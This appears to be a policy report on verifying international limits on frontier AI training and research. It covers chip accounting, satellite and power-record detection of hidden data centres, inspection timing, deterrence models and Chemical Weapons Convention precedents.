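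Misuse at monitored sites does not become much harder to stop, because inspectors watch each chip and can, as a last resort, have the building's power cut. New chips are also fairly easy to follow, because so few companies can make them. Production depends on Taiwan's factories and ASML's machines, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the packaging that joins this memory to the processors. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today and expect it to remain so for some years.

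The search for undeclared chips is the first method to fail as sites get smaller, because small sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings of similar size to confuse them with. If states tracked every new chip, they would have to search only once, for the chips that already existed when the agreement began. That is a good reason to start tracking early, since every month of untracked sales adds to the number of chips they will later have to find.

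Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only technical feasibility. They do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which makes the first two sub-problems look easier than they would be between rivals. Huawei, for example, sells its AI chips mostly within China, so a foreign verifier could track them from the factory only if the Chinese government gave it access.

### The chip accounts

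To assess how much could be hidden today, Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, of who owns the world's frontier AI chips.

| Owner | Chips, in millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI could name | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese owners, as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other known and unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

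That leaves about 4.5 million chips without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, but nothing suggests that one owner has them all. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists dozens of small cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that run their own models among the "other" owners.

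Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, so a verifier could begin by asking them about their chips. But Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not show which country a chip is in, and they count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, not to the AI developer that uses them. They also rely largely on sales records, and sellers often record a sale when the hardware reaches a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone switches it on.

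The accounts can also be wrong by as much as the amount a verifier is looking for. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a correction in April 2026 removed about a million H100-equivalents from the "other" category because some of Oracle's chips had been counted twice. That was about 5 per cent of the total, and about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. (The figure also implies that the 20.2 million "chips" are really H100-equivalents.)

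Smuggling shows why the uncertainty is hard to reduce. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI made one estimate by adding up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases. It made another by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell. The two results overlap, which is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of diversions. Before any other adjustment, 300,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total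 of 375,000 at the high rate and 3 million at the low one.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own check of its sites found about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 gave investigators something specific to ask about, but it did not show where the chips were. Epoch AI's model allows that none may have reached China.

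A treaty would give China more reason to help find smuggled chips. Selling them is legal there, so the American government has been looking for them with little Chinese help. Under an agreement, the Chinese government would have to declare them. It may not have a full list, and a declaration made in good faith could miss hundreds of thousands of chips. An amnesty for owners who came forward in the first few months would make honest mistakes less common, so undeclared chips found later would be stronger evidence of deliberate concealment.

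### What satellites and power records can show

The other approach is to look for the buildings that house the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how a small team does this with public sources. When a newspaper reported that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings, and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They look for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the building can shed, and from that its power and the number of chips inside.

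In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. But its estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft data centre was badly wrong because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten had used a figure of 15 per cent in July. Compute missing from the database may not be hidden, because Epoch AI looks mostly for large sites and has covered the United States best. It says that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Epoch AI can also assess sites in countries that publish less. Its *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, using satellite images, company disclosures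 and what is known about Huawei's chips.

A treaty body would need a more explicit method, because a state accused on the basis of satellite images would want to repeat the analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its general approach but not the details of how to read the images, and that a rival model from the firm SemiAnalysis is available only for purchase.

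Whether a site can be found depends more on its size than on anything else. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can detect most sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. At that size, the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents it resembles the equipment on many ordinary commercial buildings, and at 100 there is nothing distinctive to look for.

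The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, whose software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Software that can find half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

Deliberate concealment makes larger sites harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. They say they have not investigated concealment enough and that its potential is very uncertain.

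Electricity records provide a separate check. A data centre draws a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less when people go home. But the verifier needs the electricity company's cooperation, and a steady load does not prove that a site is used for AI. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of them drawing hundreds of megawatts, and smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could conceivably visit every data centre above 10 megawatts but not every one above 0.1 megawatts, and the estimate leaves out other buildings that use as much power.

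Satellite images and power records are most useful together, since a building that looks ordinary may use unusually large amounts of electricity. Baker and colleagues also point to suppliers' records, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips and the companies that make these components record where they send them. None of this evidence would prove a violation, but it could narrow the search from thousands of buildings to a few dozen worth inspecting.

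### How long a hidden site would need

Whether a hidden site matters depends on how quickly it could break the limit. The time a run takes is

t = L / (n × 0.4 × 10¹⁵)

where L is the limit in FLOP, n is the number of H100s, and each runs at 40 per cent of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. For 10,000 H100s, the bottom line comes to 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

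| H100s at the site | Visible to satellites, without concealment? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Seldom | 1 month | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | No | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

These times may be too long. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, and an H100's peak speed with these is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips still reached 40 per cent of peak, all the times in the table would halve.

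The compute limit therefore determines how small a site the verifier has to be able to find. To break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a violator needs about 79,000 H100s, which would fill a very conspicuous building. Breaking a limit of 10²⁵ takes about 790, and 10²⁴ about 79. Satellites become unreliable at finding sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 H100s can perform roughly 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If a treaty set its limit below that, the verifier could not rely on satellites to find every site able to break it, even if nobody were hiding anything.

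A state could also use hidden chips to reach a high compute limit. If it could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months.

The proposals with the lowest limits depend most on an accurate chip count and on people disclosing what they know. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would have to account for nearly every chip in the country, because 100 missing chips out of a million (0.01 per cent) would be enough to violate it in under a year. Nobody has accounted for chips anywhere near that precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that unless inspectors can find hidden sites, they will see only the chips that owners are willing to reveal. Even so, they do not conclude that all research should go into detection, because progress may be easier on the other two sub-problems.

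### Research that needs eight chips

Limits on training would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train with less compute, so some proposals also restrict research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI examines how states could check compliance with such restrictions. He uses the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as his framework but does not specify exactly which research it would ban.

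Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of these methods. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

But engineers at AI companies report that many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances help much more at large scale. A secret group could therefore invent a method unobserved but would have trouble finding out whether it worked at large scale. If it tested the method on a large declared cluster, inspectors reviewing the training code might notice it. Scher considers this review one of the most valuable measures available. It would not detect a method that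 someone develops and uses entirely in secret.

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and academics with few resources who continue out of conviction. He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, international search warrants | Someone has to know about the project and be reachable |
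| Declared organisations that could do banned research | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers | They do not reach anyone who has not declared |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, checks on what models are asked to do | They miss chips outside the system, and research needs few |
| The spread of AI models and methods | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research, and the algorithms behind them, from spreading | They delay a secret project but do not show that none exists |

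Scher selected these from a longer list and ranked them informally, weighing their likely benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy. Five of them, including all three in the last group, make violations less likely, which gives other states some reassurance, but they do not produce evidence and so are not verification in the usual sense.

Scher prefers automated methods for checking declared organisations. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it contained banned research, so that no foreign inspector saw the rest. The inspectors would still need to know that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. A cheaper but weaker measure would be for a company to have five employees from different departments sign a statement that no banned research was under way, much as American chief executives have to certify their financial reports. Scher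 says this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

Banned research is hard to define. Inspectors can check a training run against a numerical limit, but someone has to judge whether an experiment is likely to advance frontier AI, and researchers often can't predict where their work will lead. Scher suggests that organisations register their research plans in advance. A violation would then mean either that the reviewers had misjudged the plan or that someone had evaded registration, and it would be harder to plead ignorance.

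### Whistleblowers, interviews and watched staff

Whistleblowers are at the top of Scher's list of ways to detect secret projects, and the United Nations brief on verification also includes them. Whistleblowing needs no equipment, but a small project is much less likely to have a whistleblower. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, the chance of exposure is 87 per cent for a project of 200 people and 18 per cent for a project of 20. These estimates are probably too high, because governments choose people for secret work partly for their loyalty. The calculation still suggests that secrecy limits a project's size.

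Scher's model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This would be difficult to copy for secret state projects, because an engineer would be reporting their own government to a foreign body, rather than reporting a company to their government, and most countries would treat that as espionage. Scher therefore suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A rival's intelligence service could use the same offer to recruit spies, or send a false informant to justify an inspection. An international body should therefore probably run the scheme and look for physical evidence before acting on a tip.

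Interviews have a firmer basis in existing treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that officials from the researcher's own country could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. Their presence would protect innocent researchers from foreign pressure, but it would also discourage frightened researchers from talking.

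Lie detectors would add little. American intelligence agencies use them, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Suppose 20 of 10,000 researchers work on a secret project, and a test catches 80 per cent of liars but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest people. It would flag 16 of the secret project's researchers and 998 people who had nothing to do with it. Scher sees weak signals like this only as a reason to investigate further.

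Monitoring at work could go much further. Scher discusses software that records activity on researchers' work computers, secure offices where they cannot have personal devices, and auditors who work permanently inside the organisation. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The draft treaty that Scher starts from would also let states track where former AI researchers work. He estimates that probably tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to make this practical.

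Looking for prohibited research would also heavily burden people who have done nothing wrong. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who watch reactors, these inspectors would watch what people read, write and try out. Scher acknowledges that governments could use such powers for political repression, wider surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could harm research that nobody meant to ban. An authoritarian government would get a list of its best computer scientists and an international justification for tracking them. Democratic governments would have to explain to their citizens why a body that answers partly to a rival country may inspect their laptops.

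Scher replies that some mechanisms are less intrusive than others. Whistleblower channels intrude on almost nobody, and automated review could pass only suspicious cases to human reviewers. As AI systems take over more research, inspectors could watch those systems, which raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. This reply answers the objection fairly well for declared companies, whose staff often already work under monitoring software. It is weaker for secret projects, where several of the tools, such as covert intelligence, searches and sting operations, are intrusive and most of the people investigated will be innocent. Independent judges would help, and Scher suggests that an international judge acceptable to the host country could approve searches.

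The law itself might reduce prohibited research more than monitoring does. Scher guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because most people and investors avoid serious crimes. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on governments enforcing the ban, which a state would be unlikely to do against staff on its own secret project.

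Scher is still unsure how easy research restrictions would be to verify, and thinks secret data centres are the hardest part. A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts. Colleagues can notice that the experts are gone, and the experts can be interviewed or persuaded to talk. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any staff.

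## How much certainty is enough, and how quickly it must come

No verifier can rule out every hidden chip or secret research team, so states have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Harack and colleagues write that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They imagine a system that checks 80 per cent of a state's computing hardware with perfect certainty, and say that how much the other 20 per cent should worry the verifier depends on why the states wanted the agreement.

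### What a verifier needs to know

A national regulator asks whether a particular company broke a particular rule. A company whose incident report reaches California a day late has broken the law, even if the delay harmed nobody. The regulator can usually take its time, because the courts will still have power over the company next year.

In arms control, the usual question is whether the other parties would notice a significant violation in time to respond. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman explained this standard in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio on the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union had just signed. They defined adequate verification as the level that makes timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation.

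They also argued that the United States did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, because no judge had authority over both countries. It could ask the Soviet Union about anything that made it uneasy, and the reply would be further evidence. Compared with a regulator, a treaty partner can therefore act on weaker evidence and overlook some small breaches, but it has much less time.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

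American officials argued for years about what to call this standard. In *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass traces "adequately verifiable" to President Nixon's instructions to his negotiators. Congress put "adequate verification" into law in 1977. The House had proposed "effective", but the Senate found "adequate" less ambiguous. Specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied something absolute. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they graded adequacy by five levels of confidence, from high to very low.

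Krass describes three schools of thought about how strict verification should be. The "substantive" school cared only about violations that could affect the military balance. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, argued that such violations put a cheat in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to hide would not be worth the political risk and cheating big enough to matter would be detected in time. The "legalistic" school thought every violation mattered, because a state that got away with small ones would try larger ones. The "metaphysical" school wanted proof that no violation existed. One of its members made the complaint, true by definition, that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden.

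Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, "adequate" verification meant detecting any militarily significant cheating in time to respond effectively. President Reagan's administration revived the term "effective" verification, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* calls a more stringent test that emphasised on-site inspection. Yet according to the New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's negotiators, defined it in almost the same words as the earlier standard. He added that the response should deny the violator any benefit.

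The Senate hearings on the INF Treaty in 1988 tested the new standard. "No treaty in and of itself can fully guarantee compliance with its terms," Secretary of State George Shultz testified (the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact*). He promised that the administration would "react vigorously" to any apparent violation. Senator Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, produced a top-secret document that he said raised doubts about Soviet compliance. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still used the older term, calling the treaty "adequately verifiable" (the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Opens Drive for Arms Pact Approval*).

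The officials argued that hidden missiles would not give the Soviet Union a militarily significant force. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* accepts that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles, but argues that it could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing.

This argument is weaker for AI. A state can test a secret model in the same building where it trained it, and the model needs no bases or launch crews. Running it on a large scale would take many chips, which the verifier might notice, but designing a weapon or planning a cyberattack might take far fewer. The double bind holds only if the violations that matter are hard to hide.

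### From kilograms of plutonium to chips

The IAEA defines "a violation that matters" and "in time" with numbers. Its significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion. The table uses the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary. The timeliness goals in it apply unless the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

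| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Even under this system, a state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the bomb's parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to notice, although it would still have to assemble them. When inspectors plan how many items to check, the glossary defines a "high" probability of detection as 90 per cent and a "low" one as 20 per cent. Inspectors usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less. According to the American think tank FDD (2017), the agency has in practice given more weight to its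 quantity goals than to its timeliness goals.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the same significant quantities but describes targets for each state, such as the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The agency bases these targets on the technical routes a state could use to obtain the material, not on how it judges the state's intentions.

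An equivalent for compute would be the number of unaccounted-for chips that could complete a forbidden training run before the next inspection. The table gives that number for H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Training limit | Inspection every month | Every three months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 960 | 320 | 79 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,600 | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 960,000 | 320,000 | 79,000 |

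More frequent inspections let the verifier tolerate more missing chips. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the significant quantity is close to the size at which satellites start to miss sites if inspections are monthly, and far below it if they are yearly.

The comparison with nuclear material fails in several ways. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be roughly as useful for making a bomb in ten years as it is now, but better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips needed for a forbidden run. Chips can also be reused for one forbidden run after another. Once a run is finished, a single copy of its weights is a significant quantity, and a state can duplicate it as often as it likes.

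A standard based on a share of the total would not work well either. Krass describes a proposed ban on producing material for bombs. The ban counted as adequately verifiable if inspectors would probably notice secret production of more than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That allowed 1 per cent a year, enough for at least 1,000 weapons, and Brown warned that a president who accepted such a figure would probably be on the front page of the *New York Times*. For a country with 2 million H100-equivalents, 1 per cent is 20,000. Those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to perform 10²⁷.

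### How much delay deterrence can tolerate

A repeated game shows how the speed of detection affects a state's decision to cheat. Suppose a state earns R each month while everyone complies. If it cheats, it earns T a month until the others detect the violation after k months, and P a month from then on, when cooperation has ended. The discount factor δ is the value the state puts on a gain next month compared with the same gain now. Complying is worth R/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth

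[T × (1 − δᵏ) + P × δᵏ] / (1 − δ)

Compliance pays if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 0.5. A patient state with a monthly δ of 0.95 will comply if violations are detected within about 13 months. If δ is 0.8, the longest tolerable delay is about three months.

Harack and colleagues point out that δ can also stand for the probability that the two states will interact again. In that case, a state with a δ of 0.8 sees a 20 per cent chance each month that the contest will end, for instance because one side wins. So even an otherwise patient government that thinks AI will soon settle the balance of power could be deterred only if it expected quick detection.

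Detection is usually a matter of chance, not a fixed date. If the verifier has a probability q of noticing the violation each month, the same reasoning gives

q ≥ [(1 − δ) / δ] × (T − R) / (R − P)

The patient state complies if q is at least about 5 per cent a month, and the impatient one if q is at least 25 per cent, both well short of certainty.

These results depend on the violator losing its advantage after detection. Suppose a secret model gives the state a lead that the others cannot reverse, so the state still earns 3.5 a month after they find out. The right side of the first condition then becomes 2/1.5, or about 1.33. Since δᵏ cannot exceed 1, even immediate detection will not deter the state.

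Deterrence also fails if the violator doubts that the others will respond. If it expects to keep gaining 5 a month without a response, and thinks a response is 75 per cent likely, the tolerable delay for the patient state drops from 13 months to less than eight. At 50 per cent or below, even immediate detection is not enough. Past cases give violators some reason for doubt. Ifft, in a working paper for the Deep Cuts arms control project, calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. In a 2010 Carnegie Endowment publication, Perkovich and Acton argued that enforcement matters more than verification, because a state might choose to break a ban even if detection were certain.

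### Why most alarms may be false

The other parties will respond quickly only if they believe the evidence. Suppose a verifier carries out 1,000 reviews, and the state under review is violating the agreement in 5 per cent of them. Its method detects 90 per cent of violations but raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the cases where the state is complying.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
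| Violation | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No violation | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, point to a real violation, so a government that retaliated after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. The lack of an alarm is much more informative, lowering the chance of a violation from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Cutting false alarms to the IAEA's 5 per cent would raise the share of alarms that are real to 49 per cent.

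A second source of evidence helps more. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the chance of a violation is 81 per cent when both sources raise an alarm. A third such source raising an alarm brings the chance to 97 per cent. If only one of two sources raises an alarm, the chance returns to 5 per cent. But requiring two alarms before acting would catch only 81 per cent of violations. Acting on an alarm from either source would catch 99 per cent, but would also produce false alarms in 19 per cent of innocent cases.

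The verifier could investigate after one alarm and accuse only after two. This would help with a conflict that Krass describes in his conclusions for SIPRI between two purposes of verification, deterring violations and building confidence in the treaty. A system sensitive enough to deter every violator may keep accusing honest states. The legalistic school's demand that verifiers look for every minor breach would make this worse, because closer monitoring raises more false alarms.

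Independence between errors is the hardest part to achieve. Milburn and Watman noted that a new Soviet weapon would have to pass through testing, production and other visible stages. If the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting each of four stages, and the errors were independent, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. A secret AI project also has to obtain chips, prepare a site, secure a power supply and train a model. But a state that disguises the site as a factory also has an innocent explanation for the electricity, so monitors who miss the site are more likely to miss the power supply too. Milburn and Watman could also assume that a major weapon took at least ten years to develop and deploy, which gave American intelligence many chances to notice it, whereas a training run may last only a month.

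### Faster AI and shorter inspection intervals

Breakout time is how long a state needs, once it starts violating an agreement, to gain the advantage the agreement forbids. Krass adds that the violation has to stay secret until the state is ready to use its new ability. In nuclear verification, breakout time helps determine how often inspectors must visit. For AI, it probably gets shorter as the technology improves.

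METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. If a secret programme kept up that pace while everyone else stood still, and detection took 13 months, its models' time horizon would grow about twelvefold before detection. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's (2026) approximate figure for 2019 to 2025, it would grow less than fourfold. If detection took three months at the current pace, it would grow by about 80 per cent.

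The time horizon does not measure military power, and the estimates depend on the tasks chosen. In January, a revised set of tasks shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The 3.6-month figure is equivalent to about 110 days. Models are also weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. A hidden project with few chips would probably progress more slowly than the leading companies.

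*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which gives more direct evidence about breakout time. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) The assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. A secret project that needed 12 months at the old pace would need about six at the new one, or between four and nine across METR's range.

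Inspection intervals have to shrink even faster than breakout time. In the worst case, a violation starts just after an inspection. If B is the breakout time, a is the time needed to analyse and judge the evidence, and r is the time needed to respond, the longest safe interval is

I = B − a − r

Suppose a and r are two months each. A breakout time of nine months allows five months between inspections, and six months allows two. A breakout time of four months leaves no time between inspections, so the verifier has to monitor continuously and also speed up the other steps. Better sensors would not shorten the time diplomats need to agree on a response, so states would have to agree on much of the response in advance.

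The reviewed state may want longer delays to protect its secrets. But if it waited two years to open its training records, the delay would exceed even the 13 months that would still deter the patient state, so deterrence would have to come from other evidence. Harack and colleagues think both sides might accept tighter schedules to make the agreement more stable.

### Deterrence or near-certainty

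Those who think imperfect verification is enough argue that it can still deter violators. Krass asks whether a verifier needs a 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret nuclear test, or whether a 30 per cent chance would deter a state from trying one, and concludes that there is no objective answer. A government planning a secret training run has to consider every satellite, meter and employee that might expose it, and cannot be sure which of them will fail. Rejecting an imperfect agreement may also mean having no agreement, which would let a rival train whatever it likes openly.

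The case for near-certainty rests on what an undetected violation could do to its victim. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival starts a violation, and a 10 per cent chance that the verifier misses it. The chance of an undetected violation is then 0.5 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over ten years. That might be acceptable for a few hidden missiles, but not if one violation could give the rival permanent superiority. Harack and colleagues expect states to require significant certainty before accepting a major AI agreement, because states may regard secret defection as an unacceptable danger. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) suggests asking whether the other parties could reverse the damage from a violation in time. With AI they might not be able to, since they cannot recall every copy of a model.

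Much therefore depends on whether a short lead could become permanent. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers whether AI that improves AI would keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson thinks METR's findings make this moderately more likely, but that a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress. If the shortage does slow progress, a secret project with a small share of the world's chips would struggle to pull far ahead, and imperfect verification would be more acceptable. If progress accelerates without more compute, the double bind fails, because a small violation could be decisive.

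Negotiators can reduce the certainty they need by setting the limit well below the level they fear. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP but serious danger starts at 10²⁶. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would break the limit in about three days, probably before anyone noticed, but would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. A site with 79 H100s could break the limit within a year but would need a century to reach 10²⁶. Such an agreement is almost impossible to verify by the legalistic standard, but under the substantive standard the verifier has months to find the larger site and does not need to find the smaller one.

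The margin requires a low limit, which forbids a lot of harmless training, and algorithmic progress shrinks the margin every year. It also protects only against violations that need a lot of compute. A state that fears a sudden discovery in a small laboratory would still want near-certainty, which no current method can provide.

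## How a suspicion becomes a finding, and what follows

No current method provides near-certainty, so an AI agreement would also need a procedure for evidence that is worrying but inconclusive. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the most detailed procedures that states have accepted, and the MIRI-related draft treaty follows a similar sequence of steps.

### From an anomaly to an inspection

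Suppose a power meter at a declared data centre records a fifth more electricity use than the declared work should need. This anomaly could come from a hidden training run, a failing cooling system or a faulty meter.

The next step is to ask the suspected state for an explanation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state has 10 days to answer another member's request for clarification, and it must explain how its answer resolves the doubt. The requesting state can ask directly or go through the convention's executive council, which has to forward the request within 24 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the council can ask for a group of experts to examine the facts. After 60 days without a resolution, the requesting state can ask for a special session of all the members. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website is faster,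 giving the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain.

A request for clarification is much like a regulator's first letter to a company, but a company that ignores the letter can face a court order, while a state that ignores the request mainly looks more suspicious. A state that does reply is answering other governments, some of them allies, and may have a seat on the council that considers its answer.

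If doubts remain, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The requesting state has to supply the information behind its concern. The council has 12 hours to block a frivolous or abusive request, and neither of the two states can vote. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.

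A domestic search usually requires a judge to look at the evidence first. Under the convention, the inspection goes ahead by default, and the council considers afterwards whether the request was an abuse. If it was, the accuser may have to pay some of the costs.

The MIRI-related draft requires the host to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The host could not remove 10,000 chips unnoticed in a day, but it could erase a model's weights and logs. AI inspectors would therefore depend on records that the host had committed to before the call.

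### A right that states have not used

Wasil and colleagues include challenge inspections among the powers that have played "crucial roles" in making agreements effective. But no state is known to have requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so any effect they had there can only have come from the threat of an inspection.

States have had occasion to request a challenge inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, states tend not to use the procedure when a great power backs the suspected violator. An accuser also risks exposing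 its sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect looks innocent.

The convention's members found another way to investigate Syria by creating a special team. In 2020, the team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in late March 2017. This was the first time the convention's technical staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks.

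Wasil and colleagues partly blame Russian vetoes at the UN Security Council for the lack of a stronger response. The members restored Syria's vote in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026), after rebels had overthrown the government that used the weapons. The suspension was easy to reverse, but there is little sign that it changed that government's behaviour.

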